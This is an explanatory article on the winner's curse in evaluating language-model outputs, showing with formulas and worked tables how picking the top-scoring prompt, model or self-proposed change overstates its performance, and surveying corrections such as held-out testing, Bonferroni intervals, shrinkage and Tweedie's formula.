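# Selection among many AI-generated candidates and the winner's curse in evaluation

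## What is selected, what is scored and what is reported

When people measure several things with some error and keep the one with the highest measurement, that measurement is on average too high. This statistical effect is called the winner's curse, and it occurs even when nobody cheats and the test is sound. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) note in *SOTA or Luck?* that it is well understood in auction theory, genetics and clinical trials but largely unexamined in the evaluation of large language models. It matters there because these models can produce many answers, prompts and programs, and the obvious way to choose among them is to score them all and keep the best.

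*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes a step that many current systems share. The system proposes a change, scores it on a finite set of tasks and keeps it if it scores better than what it would replace. Prompt optimizers revise a model's written instructions this way. Agents (models that act through software tools) revise their own memories, tools and scaffolds (the code that feeds the model and carries out its actions). Other systems have a language model rewrite whole programs. In all of them, the score used to decide what to keep is also logged as the measure of progress.

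A *candidate* is one of the options being compared, such as an answer, a prompt, a program or a trained model. Its *score* is its measured performance on a finite set of items, such as exam questions or coding tasks, or according to an imperfect judge. Its *true performance* is the average it would reach on unlimited new items from the same source, judged correctly. Nobody observes true performance directly, so the score is used as an estimate. The *selection set*, which machine-learning papers often call the validation set, contains the items whose scores decide which candidate is kept. A *held-out set* contains items that played no part in producing or choosing the candidate. *Noise* is the part of a score that comes from the particular items, the random seed or the judge rather than from how good the candidate is.

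The US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. A model that answers 79 of 100 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 79 percent, but that figure is a noisy estimate of its generalized accuracy. The winner's curse arises when someone uses the figure to predict how the model will do on the next thousand questions.

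### Standard error, confidence interval and bias

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. The score would vary from sample to sample, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, so halving it requires four times as many questions. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage of text are not. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

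A *95 percent confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true performance.

*Bias* is the error that remains when a measurement is repeated many times and the results are averaged. A score can be very noisy and still be unbiased. For example, a ten-question quiz measures a student's knowledge imprecisely, but its scores are not systematically too high or too low.

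### Twenty equal models

Suppose that twenty models each answer 70 percent of questions correctly in the long run, and that each takes a test of 100 questions. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. Most of the scores land between 65 and 75, and a few land further out. The highest of the twenty averages about 78.6 percent. (That figure treats the scores as following a bell curve. With whole numbers of correct answers and independent models, it is 78.3.)

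All twenty are equally good. A team that runs this contest and reports the winner's score will, on average, report a score more than 8 points too high. On 100 fresh questions, the same model will average 70. The *overstatement* is the winner's score minus its true performance. For a claimed gain over an earlier version, it is the measured gain minus the true gain. The overstatement grows with the noise and, more slowly, with the number of candidates.

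The usual error bars do not correct for selecting the top scorer. A model that scores 79 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 71 to 87, which excludes the true value of 70. A single model picked in advance has about a 3 percent chance of scoring that high. But with twenty independent models, at least one reaches 79 about 44 percent of the time, and the winner's interval then misses the true value. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) makes the general point that conventional estimates are biased and conventional confidence intervals unreliable after this kind of selection.

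The winning score is biased upward even when each model's score is unbiased. Suppose we choose model seven before seeing any results. Over many repetitions its score averages exactly 70, as does every other model's. The winner in each repetition is whichever model had the best luck, so the winning score is never lower than model seven's and is usually higher. Its average is therefore above 70. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in leaderboards, where each model's score is unbiased but sorting the scores adds an effect that no single model's standard error can capture.

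The same thing happens in ordinary machine-learning practice. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) describes an experiment in which Varma and Simon tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where its actual error rate was 50 percent. The best setting they tried had a measured error rate of 41.7 percent. Anyone who took that number at face value would have thought the classifier had learned something.

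All twenty models in the example existed before the test began. Many systems instead generate new candidates based on how earlier ones scored on the same items, and this adaptive reuse of the items causes additional problems.

### Three quantities behind one reported number

Twenty equal models all have the same true performance, but real candidates differ, so the reported score can be used to estimate several different quantities.

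Suppose three models have true performances of 65.4, 70 and 74.6 percent, and each score carries independent noise with a standard error of 4.6 points, so that neighbouring models are one standard error apart. Over many repetitions, the highest score averages 75.6 percent.

A reader of that score may want to know the true performance of the winner, the particular model that scored highest this time. If the middle model won by luck, its true performance is 70 percent, whatever it scored. Anyone about to use the model cares about this number, and a test on held-out items estimates it.

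Someone else may want the true performance of the truly best candidate in the pool, whether or not the search found it. This is 74.6 percent in every repetition. The top score overestimates it as well, though by less. Van Hasselt proves that the highest of several unbiased scores is on average at least as high as the best candidate's true performance. The two are equal only if the best candidate is certain to get the top score or, when several candidates are equally best, if all of them are certain to tie for it. He also reports a finding by earlier statisticians that no unbiased estimator of the best candidate's performance exists for most families of distributions that matter in practice.

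The remaining quantity is the average true performance of the winning model when the whole procedure of searching and deploying the winner is repeated many times. Here it is 73.1 percent, because the best model wins only about 73 percent of the time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that this is the right target for evaluating a tuning method. They define it as an average over the development items the tuner receives, the tuner's random choices and the new items on which its result will run. They distinguish the retrospective question of which candidate looked best on the items at hand from the operational question of what to expect from running the same search again and deploying its result. The two questions have the same answer when there is no search, because the system is then fixed before anyone looks at the data.

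A held-out test of one optimized prompt is good evidence about that prompt but weak evidence that the optimizer beats a rival optimizer, since another run might have returned a better or worse prompt.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, who study experiments that compare versions of a product or policy, tie the first two quantities together with an identity. They measure the winner's score against the winner's own true performance (the "selective" winner's curse) and against the truly best option's (the "global" one). The difference between the two is the *regret*, which is what the decision-maker loses by deploying the winner when something better was available:

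selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

In the three-model example, the averages are 2.5 points, 1.0 point and 1.5 points. Papers use the phrase "winner's curse" to mean different things. Here it means the selective version, which is the difference between the winner's score and its own true performance.

### Why choosing the best can still pay

Picking the model with the highest score is still a good choice. Picking one of the three models blindly would give a true performance of 70 percent on average, while picking by score gives 73.1 percent. The real improvement is about 3 points, although it appears as 5.6 points on the scoreboard.

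Regret depends only on which candidate the decision-maker picks, not on its estimated score. Berman and colleagues therefore recommend picking the option with the highest average to keep regret low when the options really differ, even though that average can be a poor forecast of how the winner will perform. When the options do not differ, all choices are equally good.

James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, simulated a choice among three options, each measured with a standard error of one. They varied the gap between neighbouring true values to see how it affected the quality of the choice and the size of the exaggeration. The figures below come from their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

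| Gap between true values (in standard errors) | Chance of picking the best option | Average overstatement (in standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The overstatement is largest in the top row, where the choice makes no difference, and almost disappears in the bottom row, where the choice is nearly always right. Van Hasselt likewise identifies equally good candidates with equal noise as a worst case for overstatement in the highest score. The middle rows are harder to interpret because selection brings both a real benefit and a misleading score. An error in the original simulation gave an overstatement of 0.22 at a gap of one, less than half the correct value, which suggests that the effect is easy to underestimate.

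### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea comes from a 1971 paper on sealed-bid auctions for drilling rights by Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company wanted to avoid repeating a sale in which it had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains the engineers' reasoning. Suppose that a tract is worth the same to every company, and that each company's experts estimate its value without bias. Some estimates will still be far too high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to be the company whose experts overestimated the tract's value the most. Estimates did vary widely. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope,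 the winning bids added up to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million.

Thaler distinguishes two ways the winning bidder can be cursed. It may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may make a smaller profit than its experts led it to expect. Only the second, milder version carries over to evaluation, where nobody pays for a high score but the result is worse than expected.

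The effect is easy to produce in a classroom. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars worth $8 to business students. The students' estimates of the value averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Evidence from the actual leases is mixed. One study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another, using different assumptions about prices and interest rates, found that firms made money overall, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

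In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, whereas in decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty, one analyst estimates the value of many options and picks the highest. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, trace this version of the winner's curse to Harrison and March in 1984 and to Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Smith and Winkler showed that a decision-maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment on average, purely because of the selection. A team that scores many prompts or models and keeps one is in the same position as the analyst.

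Researchers still often fail to correct for the winner's curse, even though the effect is known. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler's article, for papers that used data to design a better policy and then reported how much better it was. Of the 55 papers they found, 53 measured the improvement with a method that does not correct for the winner's curse, and 35 of those 53 used the same estimated model to choose the policy and to value it.

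## How much the best score overstates, and what sets the size

In the example of twenty equal models, each score had a standard error of 4.6 points, and the winner's score was too high by 8.6 points on average, or 1.87 standard errors. For equally good candidates whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that multiplier depends only on the number of candidates. The calculations below extend the example to other numbers of candidates, then to candidates that differ in quality and to candidates with similar errors. In all of them, the candidates exist before anyone scores them.

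### Equally good candidates

Suppose that K candidates have the same true performance, and that each score equals this performance plus an independent error. The errors come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation e. The candidate with the largest error wins, so the overstatement is the average size of the largest of K errors:

overstatement = e × m(K)

Here m(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, meaning draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To calculate it, let Φ(x) be the probability that a single draw falls below x. The largest draw falls below x only if all K of them do, which has probability Φ(x)^K. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its average is

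m(K) = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

where φ is the standard bell curve. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives twice this integral as the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws, and notes that beyond five draws it generally needs numerical integration. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values for up to 200 draws. For larger pools, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the formula (0.2069 ln ln K + 0.942)⁴, which works up to 100 million.

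| Candidates (K) | Expected maximum m(K) | Shortcut √(2 ln K) | Shortcut too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 33% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 5.26 | 8% |

The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates because the tail of a bell curve is thin. About one draw in 44 lands more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 740 more than three, and one in 32,000 more than four. A team that tries 1,000 candidates instead of 10 therefore roughly doubles its overstatement.

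Many papers use √(2 ln K) instead of the exact value. For example, *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses it to estimate the order of magnitude of the bias when researchers choose among many forecasting methods on the same historical data. The shortcut is an upper bound because its derivation replaces the largest draw with a sum over all K draws. It is close to the exact value only when a single extreme draw dominates the sum, which requires a very large K. Hu and Tang point out that with four candidates it gives 1.67, while the correct value is 1.03. A team that subtracted the shortcut's value from its winning score would correct far too much.

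The other factor, e, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. For candidates that are right 70 percent of the time, choosing the best of ten overstates by 7.1 points on 100 questions, 3.5 points on 400 and 1.8 points on 1,600. Choosing the best of 1,000 overstates by 14.9, 7.4 and 3.7 points. So a team that widens its search from 10 candidates to 1,000 needs only about 4.4 times as many questions to keep the overstatement the same. These figures assume that the questions are independent. Errors in successive forecasts of a time series tend to be alike, so *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning* replaces the number of test windows with a much smaller effective number.

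Early test items add more than later ones to the overstatement in the leader's total score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) considers equally good models that answer the same items one at a time, and tracks the leader's total. The excess of this total over the model's expected total grows with the square root of the number of items, so the first quarter of the test produces half of it. With bell-shaped noise, the 26th item adds less than a tenth of what the first one added. Because the excess grows more slowly than the number of items, the overstatement in the average score shrinks as the test gets longer.

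### Where the bell curve misleads

Test scores can't exceed 100 percent, but the formula is based on a bell curve, which has no upper limit. A candidate whose true performance is 97 percent can score at most 3 points too high, even if the formula gives a larger figure.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the overstatement for eight candidates made from one language model by varying its randomness setting, whether it saw worked examples and whether it reasoned step by step. They treated each candidate's results on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, as its true performance, and then drew 20,000 small tests from those questions. With 64 questions per test, the top score exceeded the best candidate's true performance by 3.09 points on average.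 A statistical model with normal noise predicted 3.05.

The normal model predicted too large an excess for simple classifiers that recognised handwritten digits or diagnosed breast cancer with more than 95 percent accuracy. With eight items for each classifier, it predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4. Across all the pools, the measured excess was typically 60 percent of the normal model's prediction when the whole evaluation used 16 items, and 96 percent when it used 1,024. The normal model is therefore most likely to exaggerate the excess for tiny tests and nearly perfect candidates.

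Noise that doesn't follow a bell curve can make the overstatement larger than the formula predicts. Viakhirev and colleagues proved an upper limit on the overstatement for independent noise of any shape. For K candidates with equal noise, the limit is at most e × √((K − 1)/2). With twenty candidates that is 3.1e, against 1.87e for a bell curve. The noise in averages over many questions stays close to a bell curve, so their overstatement does not approach the limit in large pools. But the scores that a reward model gives to single answers can have heavy tails, which matters for best-of-n sampling.

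### Candidates that really differ

Now suppose that the candidates' true performances differ and also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s points around the pool's average. Scores now vary for two reasons, and their variance is s² + e². The *reliability ratio* is the share of this variance that comes from real differences:

reliability ratio = s² / (s² + e²)

The winner's *measured advantage* is its score minus the pool's average. On average this is √(s² + e²) × m(K), because the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation √(s² + e²).

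To find out how much of the advantage is real, consider all candidates that score 10 points above the average. Some of them are excellent and had ordinary luck, and more of them are ordinary and had excellent luck. When both the true performances and the errors are normal, the average true performance of this group is 10 points times the reliability ratio above the pool's average. Selection uses nothing but the scores, so the same rule holds for the winner:

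real advantage = reliability ratio × measured advantage

overstatement = (1 − reliability ratio) × measured advantage

Hu and Tang derive this split for changes that a language model proposes to its own instructions. They note that when the errors are independent, the split is the breeder's equation, which geneticists use to predict the response to selective breeding.

Suppose sixteen candidates are right about 80 percent of the time, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. On a 100-item test, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(4 + 16) = 4.47 points, and the winner's measured advantage over the average candidate is 4.47 × 1.77 = 7.9 points on average. The reliability ratio is 4/20, so a fifth of that advantage is real.

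| Items per candidate | Noise (e) | Reliability ratio | Measured advantage | Real advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

(Rounding explains the mismatch in the last row.)

The team with the longer test selects a better candidate but measures a smaller advantage for it. Someone who saw only the measured advantages would prefer the shorter test's winner, at 7.9 points, to the longer test's winner, at 5.0, although the longer test's winner is better by almost a point. With perfect measurement, the measured and true advantages would both be 3.5 points.

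Adding test items reduces the overstatement more when candidates differ in quality than when they are equally good. Quadrupling the number of items cuts the overstatement roughly in half when noise dominates the differences in scores, and to nearly a quarter of its size when real differences dominate. The second reduction is larger because the extra items shrink the noise and also make the selection depend less on luck.

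Adding candidates from the same source, by contrast, increases both the real advantage and the overstatement in proportion to m(K), so the split between them stays the same. On the 100-item test, going from 16 to 100 candidates raises the real advantage from 1.6 to 2.2 points and the overstatement from 6.3 to 9.0.

A team that can grade only a fixed number of answers has to choose between more candidates and more items. The table below shows four ways to allocate 1,600 graded answers, again with a spread of 2 points and about 80 percent accuracy.

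| Candidates | Items for each | Measured advantage | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 200 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 100 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 50 | 12.4 | 1.4 |

The measured advantage more than quadruples, while the real one hardly changes. Two teams with the same budget could therefore deliver equally good winners but report very different results, only because one tested more candidates with a shorter test.

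The best way to divide the budget between candidates and items depends on the size of the real differences between candidates. The formula gives a pool of about five candidates and as many items as the budget allows when those differences are tiny compared with the noise, and a wide search when they are large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint on choosing among prompts, reports the same pattern. On tasks where accuracy was already near its maximum, the best plan used almost the whole budget on items, while on a task with room for improvement, trying more prompts remained worthwhile.

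The split assumes that true performances follow a bell curve, which they may not in real pools. A few very bad candidates increase s a lot without separating the good ones at the top, so the ratio makes the winner look more trustworthy than it is. Hu and Tang saw this in some of their pools. The noise may also differ between candidates. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning* notes that candidates with more variable scores are more likely to win, since one favourable swing is enough for a high score and nobody looks at the unfavourable ones.

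### Clear leaders and near-ties

In Smith and Winkler's simulation, the overstatement was largest when the options were equally good, and the same holds however quality is distributed in the pool. When candidates are equally good, the one with the largest error always wins, and no winner's error can be larger than that. A strong candidate in an unequal pool can win with only an average error.

The simplest case has two candidates. Let D be the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, and let g be the gap between their true performances. The winner's average overstatement is exactly D × φ(g/D). If each score has independent noise of 4 points, D is 5.7, and the overstatement is 2.3 points when the candidates are equally good, 0.8 points when one is 8 points better, and 0.04 points when one is 16 points better. In the last case the better candidate wins 99.8 percent of the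 time, so choosing it by score is almost the same as choosing it in advance, which causes no bias.

De la Pena and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the candidates item by item. A new item adds the most bias when the candidates are tied, and none once the leader is too far ahead for one item to change who leads. If one model is truly the best, their result implies that the average bias disappears as the test grows.

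Readers should therefore be more sceptical of narrow wins. When a model beats fifty others by 15 points on a large test, its score probably overstates its ability only slightly, but when it wins by half a point, the overstatement is probably larger. In simulations of experiments with two versions of a product, Berman and colleagues found that the winner's average needed no correction for bias when the versions differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes. They recommend correcting it when the difference is smaller.

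### Near-copies and shared errors

The formulas so far treat each candidate's error as independent of the others'. But teams usually score all candidates on the same items, so if those items happen to be easy, every score goes up.

Suppose that every pair of errors has the same correlation r. Each error then consists of a common part, which all candidates share, and an individual part with standard deviation e√(1 − r). The common part raises or lowers all scores equally. It cannot change who wins, and it averages zero over repeated tests. Only the individual part contributes to the winner's curse:

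overstatement among equal candidates = e × √(1 − r) × m(K)

A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the overstatement. When candidates differ, e√(1 − r) also replaces e in the reliability ratio. In the example with sixteen candidates and 100 items, a correlation of 0.75 reduces the relevant noise from 4 points to 2. The measured advantage falls from 7.9 points to 5.0 and the real one rises from 1.6 to 2.5, the same improvement that four times as many independent items would bring. However, the winner's score still includes the error the candidates share, so it has the full standard error as an estimate of accuracy on new questions, and correlation removes only some of the systematic overstatement.

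Viakhirev and colleagues compared the two ways of using 64 MMLU-Pro questions on their eight versions of one model. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded its true performance by 3.5 points on average. When each version got eight questions of its own, the average excess was 21.4 points. (These figures add the excess over the best candidate to the regret, which the paper reports separately.) Part of the difference arises because eight questions are a much noisier test than 64, and the rest because separate questions make the versions' chance errors independent. In every comparison they could measure precisely, shared items produced the smaller excess over the best candidate. Candidates' item scores were also nearly always positively correlated, and in eight of nine pools no pair had a negative correlation.

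Correlation also reduces the *effective number of candidates*, which is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same overstatement. A team that generates 100 rewordings of one prompt has made far fewer than 100 independent tries. By the formula above, 100 equal candidates count as about 16 if their correlation is 0.5, about six at 0.75, about three at 0.9 and two at 0.95.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* estimated this number for real pools of prompts, using records of which items each prompt got right on three text-classification tasks (film-review sentiment, sentence subjectivity, and news topic). Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws, by two methods of calculation. Prompts written by a language model were especially alike, which was the opposite of the study's prediction. Their effective number was 2 to 4 percent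 of their actual number, compared with 14 to 24 percent for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations. This comparison needs some care because an effective number cannot fall below one, so a small group automatically gets a higher percentage than a large one.

The evidence comes only from short classification tasks and two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The low counts are also hard to reconcile with another of the preprint's results. Choosing the best of 100 prompts on 100 items overstated accuracy by as much as 8.8 points on the subjectivity task. The standard error on 100 right-or-wrong items is at most 5 points, so four independent draws would overstate accuracy by at most about 5 points, or about 6 with the worst noise allowed by Viakhirev and colleagues' limit. The counts are good evidence that the prompts behaved very much alike, but putting them into the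 formula could underestimate the overstatement by nearly half.

### Counting only the changes that pass

Selection can bias a result even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a team tests a single change to its system and keeps it only if it scores better than the current version. Over all tests of this kind, the measured gains are right on average. But the team's record of improvements contains only the changes that passed, and a change is more likely to pass when the measurement error is in its favor.

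Let e now be the noise in the measured gain, and let d be the true effect of the change. The average error among accepted changes is e × φ(d/e)/Φ(d/e). With 4 points of noise, this gives:

| True effect of the change | Chance of acceptance | Average measured gain if accepted | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 16% | +2.1 | 6.1 |
| 0 | 50% | +3.2 | 3.2 |
| +4 | 84% | +5.2 | 1.2 |
| +8 | 98% | +8.2 | 0.2 |

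The top row is an example from Hu and Tang, who express the error as 1.53e. A change that makes the system 4 points worse passes about one time in six, and when it does, its logged gain averages 2.1 points. The bias is greatest for the most harmful changes because they need a lot of luck to pass. Very good changes pass almost regardless of luck, so their measured gains are nearly right.

The overall bias therefore depends on how many of a system's proposals are improvements. If most are, the acceptance rule filters out little, and the accepted gains are close to the true gains. If most are harmful, as Hu and Tang found after the first round of their loops, the accepted gains are largely error. Picking the best of several proposals and accepting it only if it beats the current version produces a larger bias than picking the best without that requirement. With a fresh test for each decision,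 ten accepted changes that do nothing would add up to about 32 points of recorded progress.

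## Ways to correct the winner's score

A team can correct an inflated winning score by testing the winner again on items that did not influence the choice, or by estimating from the existing scores how much of the winner's lead was luck. The right method depends on whether the team wants to know the winner's own true performance, the true performance of the best candidate in the pool, or the average result of running the whole search again.

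Suppose the sixteen candidates in the earlier 100-question example are prompts, with an average score of 80 percent and a top score of 88. Each score has 4 points of independent noise, and the reliability ratio is 0.2.

### Testing the winner on held-out items

The most direct correction is to score the winner once on held-out items. The luck that helped it win came from the old items, so the new score is an unbiased estimate of that candidate's true performance, and the usual confidence interval is valid. Choosing among the sixteen prompts took 1,600 graded answers. Testing the winner on 400 new questions adds only 400 more, because no other candidate has to be retested, and gives a 95 percent interval of about 4 points either side. Finding the new questions is often harder than running the test.

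To measure a gain, the team also has to run the previous version on the held-out test. If both versions answer the same questions, any luck they share cancels out.

Held-out scoring stops working when the result feeds back into the choice. If the winner scores poorly and the team then tests the runner-up and reports whichever does better, that is a new selection, so the reported score is again too high on average. Reusable holdouts address this by limiting what a team can learn from each look at the held-out data. New items also don't correct errors that a judge makes every time. If an automated grader favours long answers and the winning prompt produces them, the prompt's held-out score will still be too high.

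### Splitting the items a team already has

A team without new items can choose on half of its items and score the winner on the other half. This removes the bias but leaves less data for each step. In the example, choosing on 50 questions instead of 100 lowers the winner's real advantage over the average prompt from 1.6 points to 1.2. The other 50 questions measure the winner's accuracy only to within 11 points.

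Berman and colleagues give an exact formula for the regret when there are two candidates. If g is the gap between their true performances and D is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, the average regret is g × Φ(−g/D). Suppose the true performances of two prompts differ by 8 points, and each prompt's score on the full 100-question test has 4 points of noise. The average regret is then 0.6 points if the team uses all 100 questions to choose and 1.3 points if it uses 50.

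Splitting also discards the first half's information about the winner. Andrews and colleagues derive estimates that use both halves and correct the first half for selection. These estimates are more precise than those from an ordinary split, but the best possible version is hard to compute.

*Cross-fitting* can also recover some precision. The team chooses on the first half and scores on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. It can repeat this over many random splits. But different splits may choose different candidates, and then the average doesn't describe any one of them.

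For example, suppose the two prompts have true accuracies of 80 and 72 percent. Choosing on 50 of the 100 questions picks the better prompt 84 percent of the time, so the cross-fitted estimate averages 78.7 percent, the average true accuracy of a prompt chosen this way. The team will deploy whichever prompt wins on all 100 questions, and prompts chosen that way average 79.4 percent. The cross-fitted estimate is therefore slightly low on average for the team's procedure, and the team can't tell from it whether they chose the 80 percent prompt or the 72 percent one.

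The same issue arises in *cross-validation*, where a researcher divides the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. If the researcher tries many settings and reports the best cross-validated score, that is a winner's score. *Nested* cross-validation avoids this by setting one part aside, running the entire search on the rest, and then scoring the result on the part set aside. The researcher repeats this for each part, starting the search from scratch each time.

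Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect of skipping nested cross-validation. Tuning a standard classifier's settings before cross-validation, instead of within each fold, made its error rate look lower on all thirteen data sets they used, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The differences between competing classifiers were often smaller than this bias.

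They also examined the common shortcut of tuning the settings on the first five training samples and using the median settings for all the others. Three classifiers performed about equally well under nested evaluation, but one of them appeared significantly better than the other two when it alone was tuned with the shortcut. Some test items had leaked into the tuning, but that was not the whole explanation. The shortcut still gave better results in a simulation with unlimited data and no leakage, because it measured the performance of the median of five tuned settings, which tends to be better than the single tuned setting a user would have.

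Nested cross-validation with five parts requires five complete searches, which is expensive when each search involves thousands of calls to a language model. It also fails if someone has already used all the data to write the candidates.

### Widening the interval

A team can instead keep all of its data and report a wider interval. For a prompt picked in advance, a 95 percent interval extends 7.8 points either side of the score. To allow for selection, statisticians widen all sixteen intervals until, in 95 percent of repetitions, every one contains its prompt's true score. The winner's interval is one of the sixteen, so it contains the winner's true score at least that often, whichever prompt wins.

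The simplest version is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5 percent error equally among the candidates. With sixteen candidates, each interval may miss only 0.3 percent of the time, so it has to extend 2.95 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, which is 11.8 points. With 1,000 candidates, it would have to extend 16.2 points.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the Bonferroni correction works however the candidates' errors are related, as long as each separate interval is valid. The winner's interval also contains the true performance of the best candidate in the pool. When all sixteen intervals are correct, no prompt's true accuracy is more than 11.8 points above its score, and no score is above 88, so the best prompt's true accuracy can't exceed 99.8 percent. It is also at least 76.2 percent, the lower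 limit for the winner, because the best prompt can't be worse than the winner.

The main drawback is that the interval is still centred on 88, which is too high. It also stays wide when one candidate is so far ahead that selection causes no bias.

Zrnic and Fithian's *zoom correction* avoids paying for candidates that had no real chance of winning. A simplified version starts with the Bonferroni margin, here 11.8 points, and looks at the lowest scorer. If this candidate is more than four margins behind the winner, the procedure drops it, deducts a tiny amount from the permitted error and calculates a new margin for the rest. It continues until the lowest remaining candidate is close enough to stay. (This gives the lower end of the interval. For the upper end, a candidate only has to be two margins behind.)

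Suppose that twelve of the sixteen prompts score 60 points below the winner because they lead the model to answer in the wrong format. The margin then falls from 11.8 points to 10.0. If all fifteen other prompts were that bad, it would fall to 7.9, almost the same as for a single prompt picked in advance. But four margins is 47 points, and most pools of sensible prompts are much closer together than that, so the zoom correction gives them the same lower end as Bonferroni.

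The method also shows which candidates could be the best. It keeps every candidate that scored within two margins of the winner. In the example, where each prompt was tested on 100 questions, that means every prompt that scored above about 64 percent, which is almost all of them.

### Shrinking the score towards the average

The reliability ratio gives a correction that lowers the score itself:

corrected score = pool average + reliability ratio × (score − pool average)

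In the example, the shrunken score is 80 + 0.2 × 8, or 81.6 percent. It estimates the winner's true performance without new items. If all the candidates' scores are equally noisy, shrinking leaves their order unchanged. If some candidates answered fewer questions, their scores shrink more, and a different candidate may rank first.

If both kinds of variation follow bell curves of known width, the 95 percent interval is 81.6 plus or minus 3.5 points. A held-out test would need about 500 new questions to match that precision.

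That precision depends on knowing how much the candidates really differ, which is hard to estimate from a small pool. The usual method subtracts the variance of the noise from the variance of the scores. In the example these average 16 and 20, which leaves 4. But the variance of sixteen scores changes a lot between repetitions. In about a third of them it is 16 or less, so the estimated real variance is zero and the formula assigns every prompt the pool average. Berman and colleagues add that shrinkage can pull the score too low when one candidate is far better than the rest.

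Shrinkage can also leave some bias. Andrews and colleagues ran simulations based on estimates of economic mobility in US neighbourhoods. Conventional estimates for the top-ranked neighbourhoods were often far too high, and shrinkage reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. The researchers explain that the usual form of shrinkage fully corrects the winner's curse only if the true values follow the assumed bell curve.

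The statistician Bradley Efron examined a more flexible correction in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). Let f(x) be the density of the candidates' scores, which is roughly a smoothed histogram. Tweedie's formula is

corrected score = x + e² × (slope of log f at x)

To the right of the histogram's peak the slope is negative, so the formula lowers the score. It does this because many slightly worse candidates could have reached a high score by luck, while few better ones could have dropped to it. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean 80 and variance 20, the slope at 88 is −8/20 = −0.4. The correction is 16 × −0.4 = −6.4 points, which again gives 81.6.

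The two methods differ when the scores don't follow a bell curve. In a pool of working and broken prompts, the average may fall between the two groups, where there are no prompts, so shrinking scores towards it makes little sense. Tweedie's formula instead uses the shape of the histogram near the winner. As *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains for genetic studies, the formula requires only the distribution of measured values, not of true ones. This is an advantage because, as Hayashi (2025) notes, the assumed distribution significantly affects the results of Bayesian models.

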